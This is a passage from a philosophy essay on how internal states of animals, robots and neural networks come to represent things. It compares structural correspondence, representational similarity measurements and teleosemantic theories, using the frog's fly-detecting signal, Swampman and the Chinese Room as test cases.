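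A lamp in cell 0 rules out all but one of the four pairings. After a slip, the next lit reading resets R's number and so restores that pairing. This gives us a reason to say that R was mistaken between the slip and that reading.

The lamp doesn't determine which loop the map represents. An identical loop with its own lamp in the building next door fits R's numbers just as well, and so do Newman's four acquaintances if one of them wears a hat to correspond to the lamp. A causal constraint excludes both alternatives because neither affects R. Lewis's ranking wouldn't exclude the loop next door, which is as natural as this one.

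But some rival interpretations also have the right causal connections. Suppose a wheel makes a quarter turn as the robot moves from one cell to the next. The wheel's four positions also form a loop, and R's numbers match them as well as they match the cells. On a normal lap, the robot is in cell 2 exactly when the wheel is half a turn past its position at the lamp, just as a rabbit is present exactly when a rabbit part is. Both the wheel's turning and the robot's location help produce R's readings. Naturalness is little help either, since a quarter turn seems no less natural than a stretch of floor that someone has labelled a cell.

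### Comparing the geometry of activity

Paul Churchland proposed that the content of an activity pattern in a neural network depends on its position in a space whose axes stand for features. In the 1990s, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that people can share a thought even though their brains have different neurons and connections. Unless we can say which axes in one brain match which in another, it isn't clear what "the same position" means. Churchland then dropped the labelled axes and argued that content depends on where a pattern lies relative to the network's other patterns.

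Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell (2000) turned this view into a measurement. They gave two networks the same inputs, calculated the distance between every pair of hidden activity patterns in each network, and correlated the two lists of distances. For example, if the distances between the patterns for red, yellow and green are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in one network and 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 in the other, the correlation is 1. The networks can have different numbers of units, and rotating, reflecting or uniformly stretching the patterns doesn't change the correlation. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed a similar comparison for neuroscience, where researchers can't easily match a model's units to the channels of a brain recording.

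Laakso and Cottrell's networks sorted colour chips into five colours from the light the chips reflected at each wavelength. When networks with three to ten hidden units received the data in the same form, the distances between hidden-unit activations in one network correlated at about 0.9 with those in another. These distances correlated at only about 0.3 with the distances between inputs, so the networks had not simply copied the arrangement of their inputs.

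In *Representation in Neural Networks*, Townsend (2023) repeated these experiments with consistent results, then trained several hundred new networks. Some identified people from photographs in either the CAFE or the Yale collection. Others sorted chips by hue, lightness or saturation. Townsend compared all the activity patterns, and also averaged the patterns for each category and compared the distances between the averages. The table gives the mean correlation between pairs of networks in each group.

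| Task | Hidden units | All patterns | Category averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CAFE) | 5–25 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Faces (CAFE) | 80 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Faces (Yale) | 5–25 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Faces (Yale) | 80 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Five hues | 2–25 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Eight lightness levels | 2–25 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Seven saturation levels | 5–25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The face networks correctly identified between 91% and 99% of photographs kept out of training, yet the smaller networks showed almost no similarity in how they arranged the people relative to one another. The correlation over all patterns didn't reveal this, because every network placed photographs of the same person close together, which alone can produce a high correlation. The CAFE collection has eight photographs of each of ten people. If photographs of the same person produced identical patterns, and distances between people had a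 standard deviation of 13.5% of their mean but were unrelated from network to network, the correlation over all patterns would still be about 0.83.

Colour networks of similar sizes arranged their categories similarly. These arrangements also correlated with the standard Munsell colour system at 0.89 to 0.97. Some of this agreement may come from the inputs, whose category averages already correlated with the hidden ones at 0.76 to 0.88. But the task also mattered, since networks that sorted the same chips by different properties had correlations of only 0.07 to 0.57 over all patterns.

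Townsend concludes that theories of content should take the relations between patterns into account. Nicholas Shea argued in 2007 that they needn't, because a cluster of patterns represents whichever category it correlates with most strongly, regardless of where the other clusters are. The small face networks fit Shea's view better. If arrangement determined content, these networks would represent the same people differently despite identifying them about equally well.

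### Whether shared geometry gives shared reference

Even where networks agree, the comparison doesn't explain what their states refer to. Before measuring any distances, Laakso and Cottrell matched patterns across networks by their causes, pairing those produced by the same color chip. Their method therefore answers Fodor and Lepore's question about similarity across different networks, but it assumes the connection between patterns and chips.

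Churchland thought a common reference point might be unnecessary because there would generally be only one good way to match the shapes that two networks' category averages form. This can work when the shapes are irregular. Townsend describes an experiment in which Rajeev Raizada and Andrew Connolly (2012) tried to identify which of eight kinds of stimulus had produced each pattern in a person's brain scans. They considered all 40,320 ways of labelling the eight patterns and kept the one that best matched the similarities among other people's patterns. Across six people, this correctly labelled 44 of 48 patterns. But the experimenters already knew that everyone had been exposed to the same eight kinds of stimulus, so they didn't have to work out what the patterns as a whole were about.

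If a shape is regular, its distances do not even determine which label belongs to which point. To compare the hue networks with the Munsell system, Townsend represented the five hues as equally spaced points on a circle. Moving every label round by one place leaves the distance between each pair of hues unchanged, as on the loop without a lamp, so a network's correlation of 0.89 would stay the same. The distances constrain the labels only slightly more for lightness. The eight levels are evenly spaced except for one smaller gap at the dark end, and reversing their order produces distances that have a correlation of 0.98 with the originals.

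Human judgements of colour similarity may be irregular enough to determine which of a network's internal patterns matches which colour. Even so, the patterns might not represent colours at all. A network that sorts five equally spaced positions on a clock face could arrange its patterns in the same pentagon as a network that sorts five hues, and the geometry alone would not show whether a pattern represents a colour or a time of day.

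### Correspondences that a system exploits

Defenders of structural correspondence rarely claim that it is enough for representation. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reports broad agreement that a system must also exploit the correspondence. On Williams's account, this means that the system's processing must respond to the relations among its internal states, and its success at a task must depend on how well those relations match the external ones.

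Each condition excludes a different kind of accident. In an example Williams takes from Shea, neurons differ slightly in hue, and their order from lightest to darkest happens to mirror the order of some events. The hues don't represent the events, because nothing in the brain responds to the hues. In another example, the distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain may respond to the distances between the patterns, but the patterns don't represent the asteroids, because the asteroids' positions don't affect how well the frog catches flies.

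Place cells provide the best-known candidate for a correspondence that passes. Cells for neighbouring places have strong excitatory connections, and in several models, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest route before the animal sets out. In such a model, a distorted map would produce worse routes. R passes too, because it moves through its numbers in order and would beep in the wrong cell if that order didn't match the order of the cells in its loop. Its success doesn't depend on any correspondence with the loop next door, or with a list that includes Paris and a teaspoon. Exploitation therefore excludes these rivals without any assumption about which properties are natural.

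However, the requirement may also exclude the geometry of the colour networks. Their task is only to put each chip in the right category, and Townsend acknowledges that they don't explicitly use the relations between categories. Braun and colleagues showed with their elephants that a network's classifications can stay the same when those relations change. On a strict reading, then, these networks don't represent green as more like blue than like red, although their patterns for green are closer to those for blue. Relaxing the requirement to include relations that a system could use but doesn't would let many accidental correspondences count again, because a suitable new output layer could use almost any relation among activity patterns.

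To apply the requirement, we also need to know the system's task. If R's task is to beep in cell 2, its success depends on how well its numbers match the cells. If the task is to beep when the wheel is half a turn past the lamp position, its success depends on how well they match the wheel. R does both on every normal lap. As with Q's beeping state, it would do one without the other only if the wheel slipped. Williams, following Shea, tries to identify the task from the processes that stabilised the behaviour, such as natural selection or learning from feedback.

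## Teleosemantic accounts of what a state represents

Teleosemantic theories, which philosophers began to develop in the 1980s, hold that what an animal's internal state represents depends on a function acquired through natural selection or learning. The function may belong to the state itself or to a mechanism that produces or uses it. Things can fail to perform their functions, and teleosemanticists use this to explain how an internal state can be wrong.

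### Why causes and correlations leave no room for error

The simplest causal theory holds that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. Because the paper caused the person's "cat" state, the theory implies that the state represents paper as well as cats, and that the person made no mistake. Anything else that triggered the state by mistake would also become part of its content. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a list joined by "or". The problem also arises without any error. If a friend's talk about a childhood dog reminds someone of their childhood cat, the talk causes a thought about a cat, but the thought isn't about talk of dogs.

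Correlational accounts also have difficulty explaining misrepresentation. In 1981 Fred Dretske defined a strict form of correlation, in which a state carries information about a condition only if the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* points out that such a state could never misrepresent the condition, because the state never occurs when the condition is absent.

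Requiring only a weaker correlation doesn't help much. Suppose a wheel slips on one lap in a hundred of the lamp loop, so the robot is still in cell 1 when controller Q is in the state "lamp two steps back". That state then coincides with cell 2 on 99% of laps, but with "cell 2, or cell 1 after a slip" on all of them. If a state represented whatever it correlated with best, Q's beep in cell 1 after a slip would be correct.

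### Functions that a thing can fail to perform

A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood. Most teleosemanticists explain this by the heart's history. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that a thing has the function of doing Z if Z results from its being there and it is there because it does Z. This definition is too broad. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go, his hand stays there because it conducts the current, but conducting current isn't its function.

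Later definitions therefore require a process of selection. A trait's *selected function* is an effect for which selection favoured earlier traits of the same type. Recent selection matters more than ancient selection, so a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight, although selection once favoured its ancestors' forelimbs for flying.

Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, explain how this definition allows for malfunction. A trait gets its function from its history, so it can have a function that its present structure prevents it from performing. The resulting standard is descriptive and implies nothing about what morally ought to happen. A stopped heart fails by this standard because it isn't doing what selection favoured hearts for.

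Critics object that natural selection favours success rather than truth. David Papineau answers this objection in *Teleosemantics* (2016) with the example of vervet monkeys, which look up when they hear another monkey's eagle alarm. Even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the alarms, an alarm helps the monkeys only when there is an eagle. Its function is therefore to warn of eagles, just as the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs even though almost all sperm fail.

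A harder case for teleosemantics is a belief that helps because it is false, such as an inflated view of one's own popularity that encourages one to be enterprising. Papineau replies that such a belief has two functions, boosting confidence and guiding action. When it guides action, as when someone enters a popularity contest to win money, the person needs it to be true. Papineau takes only the action-guiding function to determine content.

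### What the frog's signal means

A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving things. These are often insects, but a healthy frog will also snap at a speck of dirt. The snap depends on a signal from optic nerve fibres that Jerome Lettvin and colleagues called "bug-perceivers" in 1959. Philosophers have used this signal for decades to compare theories of content, because the theories differ on whether a frog that snaps at dirt has made a mistake.

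Dretske's later theory is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. It acquires this function when selection or learning recruits it to cause a movement because it indicates some condition. The state must be reliable during recruitment, but it can be wrong afterwards. On Dretske's strict definition of indication, the frog's signal indicated insects only if nothing else ever set it off during that period. If specks of dirt sometimes did, it indicated at most small, dark, moving things. Fodor doubted that real states are often that reliable.

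In Ruth Millikan's theory, a producer makes a representation and a consumer uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors on the occasions when there was danger at that place and time, and those occasions explain why beavers still respond to the splash. Millikan calls the way a consumer succeeded on such occasions "Normal". A representation's content is the condition that must hold for its consumer to succeed in the Normal way, so the splash means that there is danger here and now.

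Millikan's theory also includes a structural correspondence. The time and place of a beaver's tail splash correspond to the time and place of danger, and the length and direction of a honeybee's dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. The consumer's function determines which of the many available correspondences matters. In the frog, the consumer is the mechanism that moves the tongue, and its function is to provide food. It did so in the past when the signal coincided with food, so the signal means that there is food at a certain place and time.

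Oxygen and gravity were also necessary for those successes, but several interpreters exclude them because a state's content includes only conditions specific to it, and oxygen is there whether or not the signal occurs. Karen Neander raised a harder case of the same problem. Snapping didn't help a frog if the fly carried a disease or a crow was waiting nearby, so the signal should mean something like "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan answers that the frog's eye receives no information about infections or crows, so it can't have the function of producing signals with such a specific content. This reply is reasonable, but it makes content depend partly on the producer, whereas Millikan's early work seemed to derive content from the consumer alone.

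Papineau first developed his theory for creatures with beliefs and desires. A desire's content is the effect that it has the function of producing. A belief's content is the condition which guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires it works with. If hunger sends someone to the fridge, the belief behind the action is that the fridge contains food. (Since people act on many beliefs at once, Papineau applies the rule to sets of beliefs and compares different sets to find what each belief contributes.)

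Frogs probably lack desires of this kind, and separate visual channels guide their snapping, obstacle avoidance and escape from threats. Papineau therefore gives a more general rule. If a state R leads a consumer to produce behaviour B, and the consumer's purpose is to achieve E, then R represents the condition C that ensures B achieves E.

To apply this rule to the frog, we need to know what E is, because catching an insect leads to swallowing it, then to nutrients in the blood, and eventually to offspring. Papineau argues that each part of an animal has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it contributes to the larger system. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. If the blood carries no oxygen, the lungs may be at fault rather than the heart. Similarly, the prey-catching system isn't at fault if the frog catches an insect but can't swallow it. Papineau concludes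 that this system's specific function is to catch flying insects, and that the signal represents a flying insect in a certain direction.

This argument explains why E is catching rather than digesting, but it doesn't clearly show why the frog's target is a flying insect rather than something edible. An insect with no nutritional value would be as useless to a frog as a speck of dirt.

In Neander's theory, a sensory state represents what the mechanism that produces it has the function of responding to. A mechanism *responds* to something when that thing causes it to do something. An object's size, darkness and movement affect the frog's visual pathways, but its nutritional value doesn't. Selection can't have favoured the pathways for a sensitivity they never had, so Neander concludes that the signal represents something small, dark and moving.

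On Neander's view, a frog that snaps at dirt has represented it correctly. Error is still possible, because frogs with a damaged thalamus (a relay station in the brain) will snap at an experimenter's hand or their own limbs. Neander assumes that unhelpful surroundings alone can't make a healthy animal's traits fail, and Papineau thinks this assumption is wrong.

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory starts with *task functions*, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that have been stabilised by natural selection, learning or their contribution to the system's own survival. An outcome is robust if the system achieves it across a range of inputs and conditions. A state's content comes from the correlation or structural correspondence that the system exploits to achieve the outcome. Unlike Millikan, Shea doesn't need to divide the system into a producer and a consumer, which is useful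 for brains whose parts are highly interconnected.

If the frog's task function is to obtain food, the signal's correlation with small dark things doesn't fully explain the frog's success. The explanation must also include the fact that those things were often food. Shea's theory therefore seems to favour a content like those Millikan or Papineau propose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory may share their problem of overly specific contents.

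Two other proposals combine these properties. Nicholas Agar says the state represents every property that helped cause the selection, while Manolo Martínez says it represents the natural kind that explains why the properties usually occur together. The table compares the theories, and its entries for Dretske and Shea come from applying their definitions to the frog.

| Theory | What the signal means | Reason | Is snapping at dirt a mistake? |
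|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Small, dark, moving thing | The signal reliably indicated this during its recruitment, even if dirt sometimes set it off | No |
| Millikan | Food | The tongue mechanism needs this to feed the frog in the Normal way | Yes |
| Papineau | Flying insect | This ensures that the snap achieves the prey-catching system's specific function | Yes |
| Neander | Small, dark, moving thing | The visual pathways have the function of responding to these features | No |
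| Shea | Food or insect | This correlation explains how snapping obtains food | Yes |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving food | All these properties contributed to the selection | Yes |
| Martínez | Fly | This kind explains why the properties occur together | Yes |

### Properties that always went together

Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog's internal state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If, unrealistically, every small, dark, moving thing in the frog's habitat were a fly, and every fly were small, dark and moving, then a frog that snapped at one would also snap at the other, and selection couldn't favor either response over the other.

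1. Snapping at flies helped frogs to survive.
2. Every snap at a fly was also a snap at a small, dark, moving thing.
3. Therefore snapping at small, dark, moving things was equally helpful.
4. Therefore we can describe the detector's function either way.
5. If content depends on function, it depends on which description we choose.

As in the permutation arguments, the rival contents fit the same occasions. But here both are natural properties of the signal's cause, so neither a causal constraint nor a preference for natural referents rules out either of them.

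The main reply is that two properties can always occur together and still have different effects. A fly nourishes a frog only because it contains nutrients, and it sets off the frog's signal only because it is small, dark and moving. Selection can therefore favour a mechanism because it responds to one property and because the other is beneficial. This answers the fourth step, since the two descriptions refer to different causal roles.

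A more serious problem can arise even when the properties don't occur together. Suppose a change in an antelope's haemoglobin increases its uptake of oxygen, which lets it reach higher ground, where it finds better pasture and becomes healthier. Selection favours the change for all these effects. It likewise favoured the frog's detector for responding to small dark things, helping the frog catch them and getting it fed. Each theory of content picks out a different part of this sequence. Garson and Papineau note that Neander and consumer-based theorists agree about what selection favoured the mechanism for, but disagree about which part of that history determines content. More facts about frog evolution therefore won't settle their dispute.

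Neander appeals instead to vision science, where the usual view is that the visual system represents an object's surface features before anything deeper, such as its value as food. *How Frogs See the World* (2012) proposes an empirical test for theories of content and argues against relying on intuitions about frogs.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how far intuitions about what a state represents can diverge from a teleosemantic theory. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives one of them a brain state that red things trigger and that it likes being in. Kimu with the mutation climb a hill each dawn to see the red sunrise, and so escape the snorf, which hunt in the valley. The mutation spreads only because of this. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state means something like "fewer snorf this way", whereas on Neander's it means "red". Pietroski thinks "red" is plainly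 right, because a kimu would happily approach a red flag in a crowd of snorf.

Papineau replies that people who share this intuition are probably imagining a general visual system that also helps the kimu find apples or avoid blood. A state with several such uses could well mean "red", since redness would matter to all of them. If the state only led kimu away from snorf, "snorf-free" would be a less strange description of its content. On this view, a state's content depends on the range of behaviours it guides. The frog, with its separate visual channels, resembles the kimu that use the state only to avoid snorf.

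Other philosophers accept some indeterminacy. Bergman (2021) distinguishes theories that give a state an implausible content from theories that fail to give it a unique one. He considers the second problem tolerable for frogs, because the indeterminacy resembles ordinary vagueness and there are good reasons to think it doesn't extend to human beliefs. The indeterminacy would also explain why philosophers still disagree about the frog. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, instead argues that all existing theories fail to solve the indeterminacy problem and develops an "explanation-based" version of teleosemantics. Withrington (2024) offers a "causal-behavioral" version in *Frogs recognize prey*.

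### Why the fly and not its image

The distance problem concerns different things along a causal chain, rather than different properties of one thing, as in Fodor's objection. Light from a fly forms an image on the frog's retina, and the retina sends impulses that produce the signal. The image correlates with the signal at least as well as the fly does, so a theory has to explain why the signal is about the fly rather than the image.

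Dretske illustrated the problem with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets align the bacteria with the Earth's magnetic field, which leads them down to sediment with the low oxygen they need. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim up to their deaths. This is a misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured indicating both, because the bacteria find low oxygen by following the field. Adding another sensor, say for light, wouldn't solve the problem, because the combined state might only indicate "magnetic north or dim light".

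In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature's states have determinate content only if it can learn indefinitely many new ways to detect the same distant thing. No fixed list of nearby signs would then cover everything the state had the function of indicating. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so the list is eventually complete. The proposal would also deny determinate content to innate perceptions, such as those of a frog that can't learn new ways to detect flies. Dretske later dropped the learning condition as a general requirement, which left the problem unsolved for innate states.

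Consumer-based theories give a simpler answer, that the frog's state represents food, because the tongue mechanism succeeds only if there is food in front of the frog. A frog can't eat light or a retinal image. This seems right, but it creates the opposite risk of assigning content too far downstream, such as nutrients in the blood or future offspring. Papineau's specific functions are meant to prevent this.

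Neander's answer depends on the difference between means and ends. Selection favoured frogs that responded to a retinal image as a means of responding to a small, dark, moving thing, not the reverse, so the content is the thing rather than the image. The content doesn't include the thing's nutritional value, because that doesn't affect the signal. Some critics question whether this rule is consistent with the rest of Neander's theory. Peter Schulte thinks it is consistent but assigns the wrong contents in certain cases, possibly including smell. Garson and Papineau prefer consumer-based theories partly because those theories avoid this dispute.

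Rosa Cao argues that a single neuron has access to little beyond its neighbours, so its input carries information only about something like how much neurotransmitter is in the synapse. Garson and Papineau reply that if the neuron's activity leads to feeding, the relevant consumer is the feeding mechanism, which needs food to be present. Their reply works only if the consumer is the whole feeding mechanism rather than the next cell in the chain.

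### What the theories settle about the lamp loop

We can also apply these theories to controller Q's beeping state by imagining an animal that evolved with Q's three states. The animal walks round the four-cell loop, where a berry grows in cell 2, and bites where Q would beep. Earlier, the state "lamp two steps back" seemed to allow three contents: "this is cell 2", "two steps since the lamp" and "beep now", which becomes "bite now" for the animal.

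On Millikan's theory, the state means that there is a berry here, because biting fed the animal's ancestors only when there was one. If the animal stumbles and bites in cell 1, the state is incorrect. On Neander's theory, it plausibly means that a lit reading and then a dark one have just occurred, because the animal's sensors respond to light and not to berries. On this reading, the state is correct even after a stumble. Millikan can also accept "bite now" as part of the state's meaning, because she allows simple representations that both describe a situation and direct an action.

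Both theories exclude an identical nearby loop because it never fed the animal or affected its sensors, even though it matches the structure of the animal's states equally well. Selection history therefore removes the kind of indeterminacy that structural correspondence leaves. Each theory also has its own rule that removes most of the indeterminacy between food and darkness, but some remains. Neander's theory leaves some doubt about which visible features belong to the content, and Papineau's leaves some about how to describe the prey. Shea's seems to allow both food and insects. Dretske's early requirement solves the distance problem only for creatures that keep learning, if it solves it at all. Millikan's theory gives the most definite answer about the frog, but it is less definite about how specific "food" should be.

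### Functions from learning

Evolution over many generations can't explain why a state represents traffic lights or microwave ovens, which are too recent. Garson and Papineau argue that selection also happens inside an animal's brain during its lifetime. Suppose a rat enters a new environment that contains edible red things and inedible blue things. Red things activate one neuron and blue things another, and both neurons connect to a third that triggers feeding. The rat gets food only when it tries the red things, so its brain keeps the first connection and eliminates the second.

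The surviving connection has the function of causing feeding, because this effect explains why it survived. On consumer-based theories, its activity means that something edible is present, whereas on Neander's theory it means that something red is present. Selection during the rat's lifetime can thus give its states new contents, but it does not settle what those contents are.

There is some evidence that brains work roughly like this. Unexpected rewards make certain midbrain neurons release dopamine, and rats will vigorously stimulate these neurons if researchers let them. Garson and Papineau find it plausible that the dopamine selectively strengthens the synapses involved in the rewarded behaviour, although they acknowledge that neuroscientists understand this step less well.

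Justine Kingsbury objects that selection requires reproduction, and synapses don't reproduce. If outlasting others were enough, hardness would be a function of the rocks on a beach, because hard rocks erode more slowly. Garson and Papineau reply that the rocks don't compete. One rock's erosion doesn't affect another, whereas synapses on the same target neuron can affect one another's survival. Neural selection can also build on its earlier results. In zebrafish, for example, a nerve fibre from the retina that wins a competition for a target can grow new branches and connect to more cells. Garson and Papineau don't insist that selection must build on earlier results to produce functions, because the dark wings of peppered moths seem to have the function of camouflage even though they may not have spread in this way.

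Some learning doesn't involve selection by results. A dog that repeatedly hears a bell before getting food comes to expect food after the bell. This happens because neurons that are active together become connected, whether or not the connection brings a reward. For these cases, Garson and Papineau use Millikan's idea of a *derived function*. A chameleon's skin may match a shade of yellow that none of its ancestors ever met. The colour still has the function of hiding the chameleon against that shade, because the mechanism that produced the colour evolved to match whatever background is present. Similarly, the dog's learning mechanism evolved to form connections that reflect regularities in its surroundings, so the new connection can represent that food follows the bell.

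Learned functions have the advantage that researchers can observe an animal acquiring them. They can offer a rat red objects with and without food and record which connections persist, but they can't rerun the frog's evolution.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a physical duplicate of himself, Swampman, that forms by accident in a swamp. Swampman talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no history of selection or learning, so on standard teleosemantic theories his states have no functions and he has no beliefs, perceptions or desires. Many people find this conclusion absurd.

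An accidental duplicate of a frog would snap at flies and dirt exactly as the original does, but on teleosemantic theories its first snap would be neither correct nor mistaken. The two frogs would have the same wiring, activity and behaviour, so on these theories even a complete description of an internal encoding doesn't determine its content.

Neander argues that habit misleads us into assuming that Swampman's eyes have functions, because in nature anything as intricate as an eye has a history of selection. This explanation is more convincing for eyes than for thoughts. Many philosophers believe that consciousness depends only on the present state of the body, in which case Swampman would have the same experiences as Davidson. If something seems red to him, he appears to be in a state with content even without a history of selection. Teleosemanticists have answered either that consciousness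 also depends on history or that it doesn't require content.

Millikan and Neander also compare content with water. Before anyone knew water's chemistry, people could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but such water was still impossible. If content depends on history, a Swampman with beliefs is likewise imaginable but impossible. The comparison shows that our intuitions about Swampman could be wrong, but teleosemantics needs other support to show that they are wrong.

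Papineau argues in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* that Swampman is no objection to teleosemantics at all. He takes teleosemantics to be a claim about what content is in the actual world, so a merely possible exception doesn't refute it. Schulte objects that a theory meant to explain what content consists in can't allow even possible exceptions.

Shea's answer makes it easier to accept that Swampman lacks thoughts, because the lack would be temporary. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), Shea holds that Swampman has no settled content at first but can acquire it as he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success. The view would still conflict with many people's intuitions about Swampman's first moments.

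Other theorists define functions without reference to history. Bence Nanay, for example, holds that a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's organs have functions at once. Garson and Papineau think that such theories have trouble explaining malfunction. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, examines a related concern, that selection-based theories use evolutionary history to explain what should be explained by the system's present properties.

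### How the first representation could arise

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, grants that teleosemantics may explain why a state has one content rather than another, but argues that it can't explain how a physical system first comes to have representations. A state can have teleosemantic content only if selection favoured it for guiding behaviour. Wu thinks this presupposes a system already organised to use the state as a representation, when the origin of such a system is what needs explaining.

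It isn't clear that teleosemantics requires something to be used as a representation before selection can make it one. The first bacterium with a magnet inside it could have swum towards low oxygen simply because the magnet turned its body, without anything using the magnet as a representation. That magnet had no selected function yet, but if it helped the bacterium reproduce, its descendants' magnets could acquire one. If having been selected for steering bacteria towards low oxygen is enough for a simple kind of representation, selection can produce the first representation from causes and effects alone.

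Wu is concerned with a more demanding kind of representation, in which a state stands for something, affects later processing because of what it is about, and can be wrong in a way that counts as failure within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement. The bacterium's magnet probably doesn't qualify, and the frog's signal may not either. Tyler Burge has similarly objected that teleosemantics attributes representations to plants and bacteria, where they add nothing to a biological explanation.

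Some teleosemanticists defend these attributions, but others add requirements. Schulte suggests that a sensory system must have constancy mechanisms to represent anything, such as those that let an animal perceive an object as the same size at different distances. Patrick Butlin instead requires a consumer in which separate processes generate behaviour and coordinate it with conditions in the environment. Either condition would exclude the simplest cases, but a defender of teleosemantics would then have to explain how systems that meet the condition evolved from systems that don't.

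## Whether the states of robots and trained networks refer

Engineers wrote the rules that produce the internal states of robots and artificial networks, or a training procedure, rather than natural selection, adjusted those rules until the system performed well. Some philosophers think such a history can make a machine's internal state refer to something outside the machine, as evolution did for the frog's. Others think that machine states refer to nothing, or that they refer only as marks on paper do, because people read them that way.

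### Assigned meanings

Weinstein and colleagues proved that a robot's internal states can come to mirror its surroundings, but they deny that mirroring is representation. They start from logic, where a semantic function pairs each symbol with an object and each predicate with a set of objects. Anyone who says that a robot's states have content relies on such a function, often without stating it. Weinstein and colleagues propose that semantic functions are inherently arbitrary. Nothing about the word "truck" determines that it is paired with trucks, whereas a shape in mathematics determines its fundamental group, which records the different loops one can draw in it.

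Theorems show that if a robot refines its internal states until nothing surprises it, those states end up with the same structure as its environment, even if neither the robot nor its designer was trying to copy the environment. The likeness may therefore be a by-product, and it doesn't prove that the states are there to represent anything.

The truck example also suggests a reply. English speakers could have chosen another word, but given how they use "truck", someone who applies it to a bicycle is wrong. Likewise, an engineer could swap 0 and 1 throughout controller P, so it is arbitrary that the bit is 1 rather than 0 in a given cell. It doesn't follow that every interpretation is equally good once P's rules are in place. Showing that would require arguing that nothing in a robot's use or history fixes what its states mean in the way convention fixes what a word means. Weinstein and colleagues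 also want robots to learn meanings from their own histories of interaction, and it is hard to see how meanings learned that way could be arbitrary.

Enactivists explain cognition through an organism's active engagement with its surroundings instead of through internal descriptions of them. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue against attributing content to simple minds. A state has content, they hold, only if it would be true or accurate under some condition. Covariation, which is common in nature, is not enough. The rings of a tree vary with its age, but they are neither true nor false. Selection can explain why a frog's behaviour targets flies, but Hutto and Myin deny that it also explains how the frog's signal could be true or false of flies. They reserve content for creatures that take part in shared practices such as language. By this standard, P's bit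 has no content, however P came about.

Teleosemanticists answer that a function already supplies the missing condition. If the signal is supposed to occur when there is food, it is accurate when there is food and inaccurate otherwise. Hutto and Myin can accept that the frog's mechanism fails when it responds to dirt but deny that anything false has occurred, since a heart also fails when it stops, and nothing false occurs then. The dispute is then about what makes a failure count as a misrepresentation. One candidate is that the state guides behaviour in detail. A stopped heart doesn't send an animal anywhere in particular, whereas experimenters who altered the Sokoban agent's stored route could predict which way the agent would push a box.

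Weinstein and colleagues add that a robot might engage with its environment efficiently without elaborate representations, even if they would help it. P, for example, does its job without a map. But a system may contain something it could have done without, so it doesn't follow that a particular controller lacks representations.

### Sensors and symbols

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols that a computer handles only by their shapes could get their meaning from anything but more such symbols. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) says that a model without a connection to the world would have difficulty escaping this "merry-go-round" of symbols. Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. He proposed grounding a basic set of symbols through the senses. A system would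 learn from examples to sort what it senses into categories, such as horses and striped things, and name each category. It could then combine the names to understand "zebra" as a horse with stripes before seeing one.

Ten years earlier, John Searle had argued that sensors wouldn't be enough. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols. His written answers convince people outside that he understands Chinese, though he doesn't. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Some critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and motors, to connect its symbols to things in the world. Searle responded by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and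 goes on matching shapes. Searle added that these critics had conceded part of his case by accepting that a program needs causal relations to the world.

Müller thinks the only promising reply to Searle is that the whole system might understand what the man inside it does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the entire system and still understand nothing. Müller suggests that Searle was wrong to look for understanding in a central agent, since Brooks's robots have no such agent. One can also reply, on the narrower question of reference, that referring may not require understanding. On some theories, a frog's signal refers to flies even though no cell in the frog's eye understands what a fly is.

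Sensors leave some problems unsolved even for someone who rejects Searle's argument. Müller reports an argument by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi that robots built on Brooks's principles learn to recognise only the individual things they train on. Such a robot might acquire something like a proper name, but not a general term such as "horse". Sensors also don't solve the distance problem, since P's bit depends on the lamp, the light that reaches the robot and a voltage in the sensor.

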